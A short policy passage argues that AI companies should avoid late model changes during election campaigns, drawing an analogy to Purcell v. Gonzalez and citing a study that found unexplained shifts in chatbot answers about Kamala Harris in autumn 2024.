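Companies should also be careful about changing their models late in a campaign. Since *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), the Supreme Court has similarly discouraged federal judges from changing election rules shortly before a vote, because late changes can confuse voters. Cen and colleagues found that models' replies shifted several times in September and October 2024, and could match only some of these shifts to announced updates. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described its forecast of Kamala Harris's popularity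 as "a net unfavorable rating". A day later it wrote about "the challenges she faces in public perception". The cause is unknown, and the researchers had been requesting a fixed version of the model. A company that postponed optional updates until after the election would still have to correct errors and add new rulings. It should rerun its tests for slant after each change, since correcting one answer can alter others.
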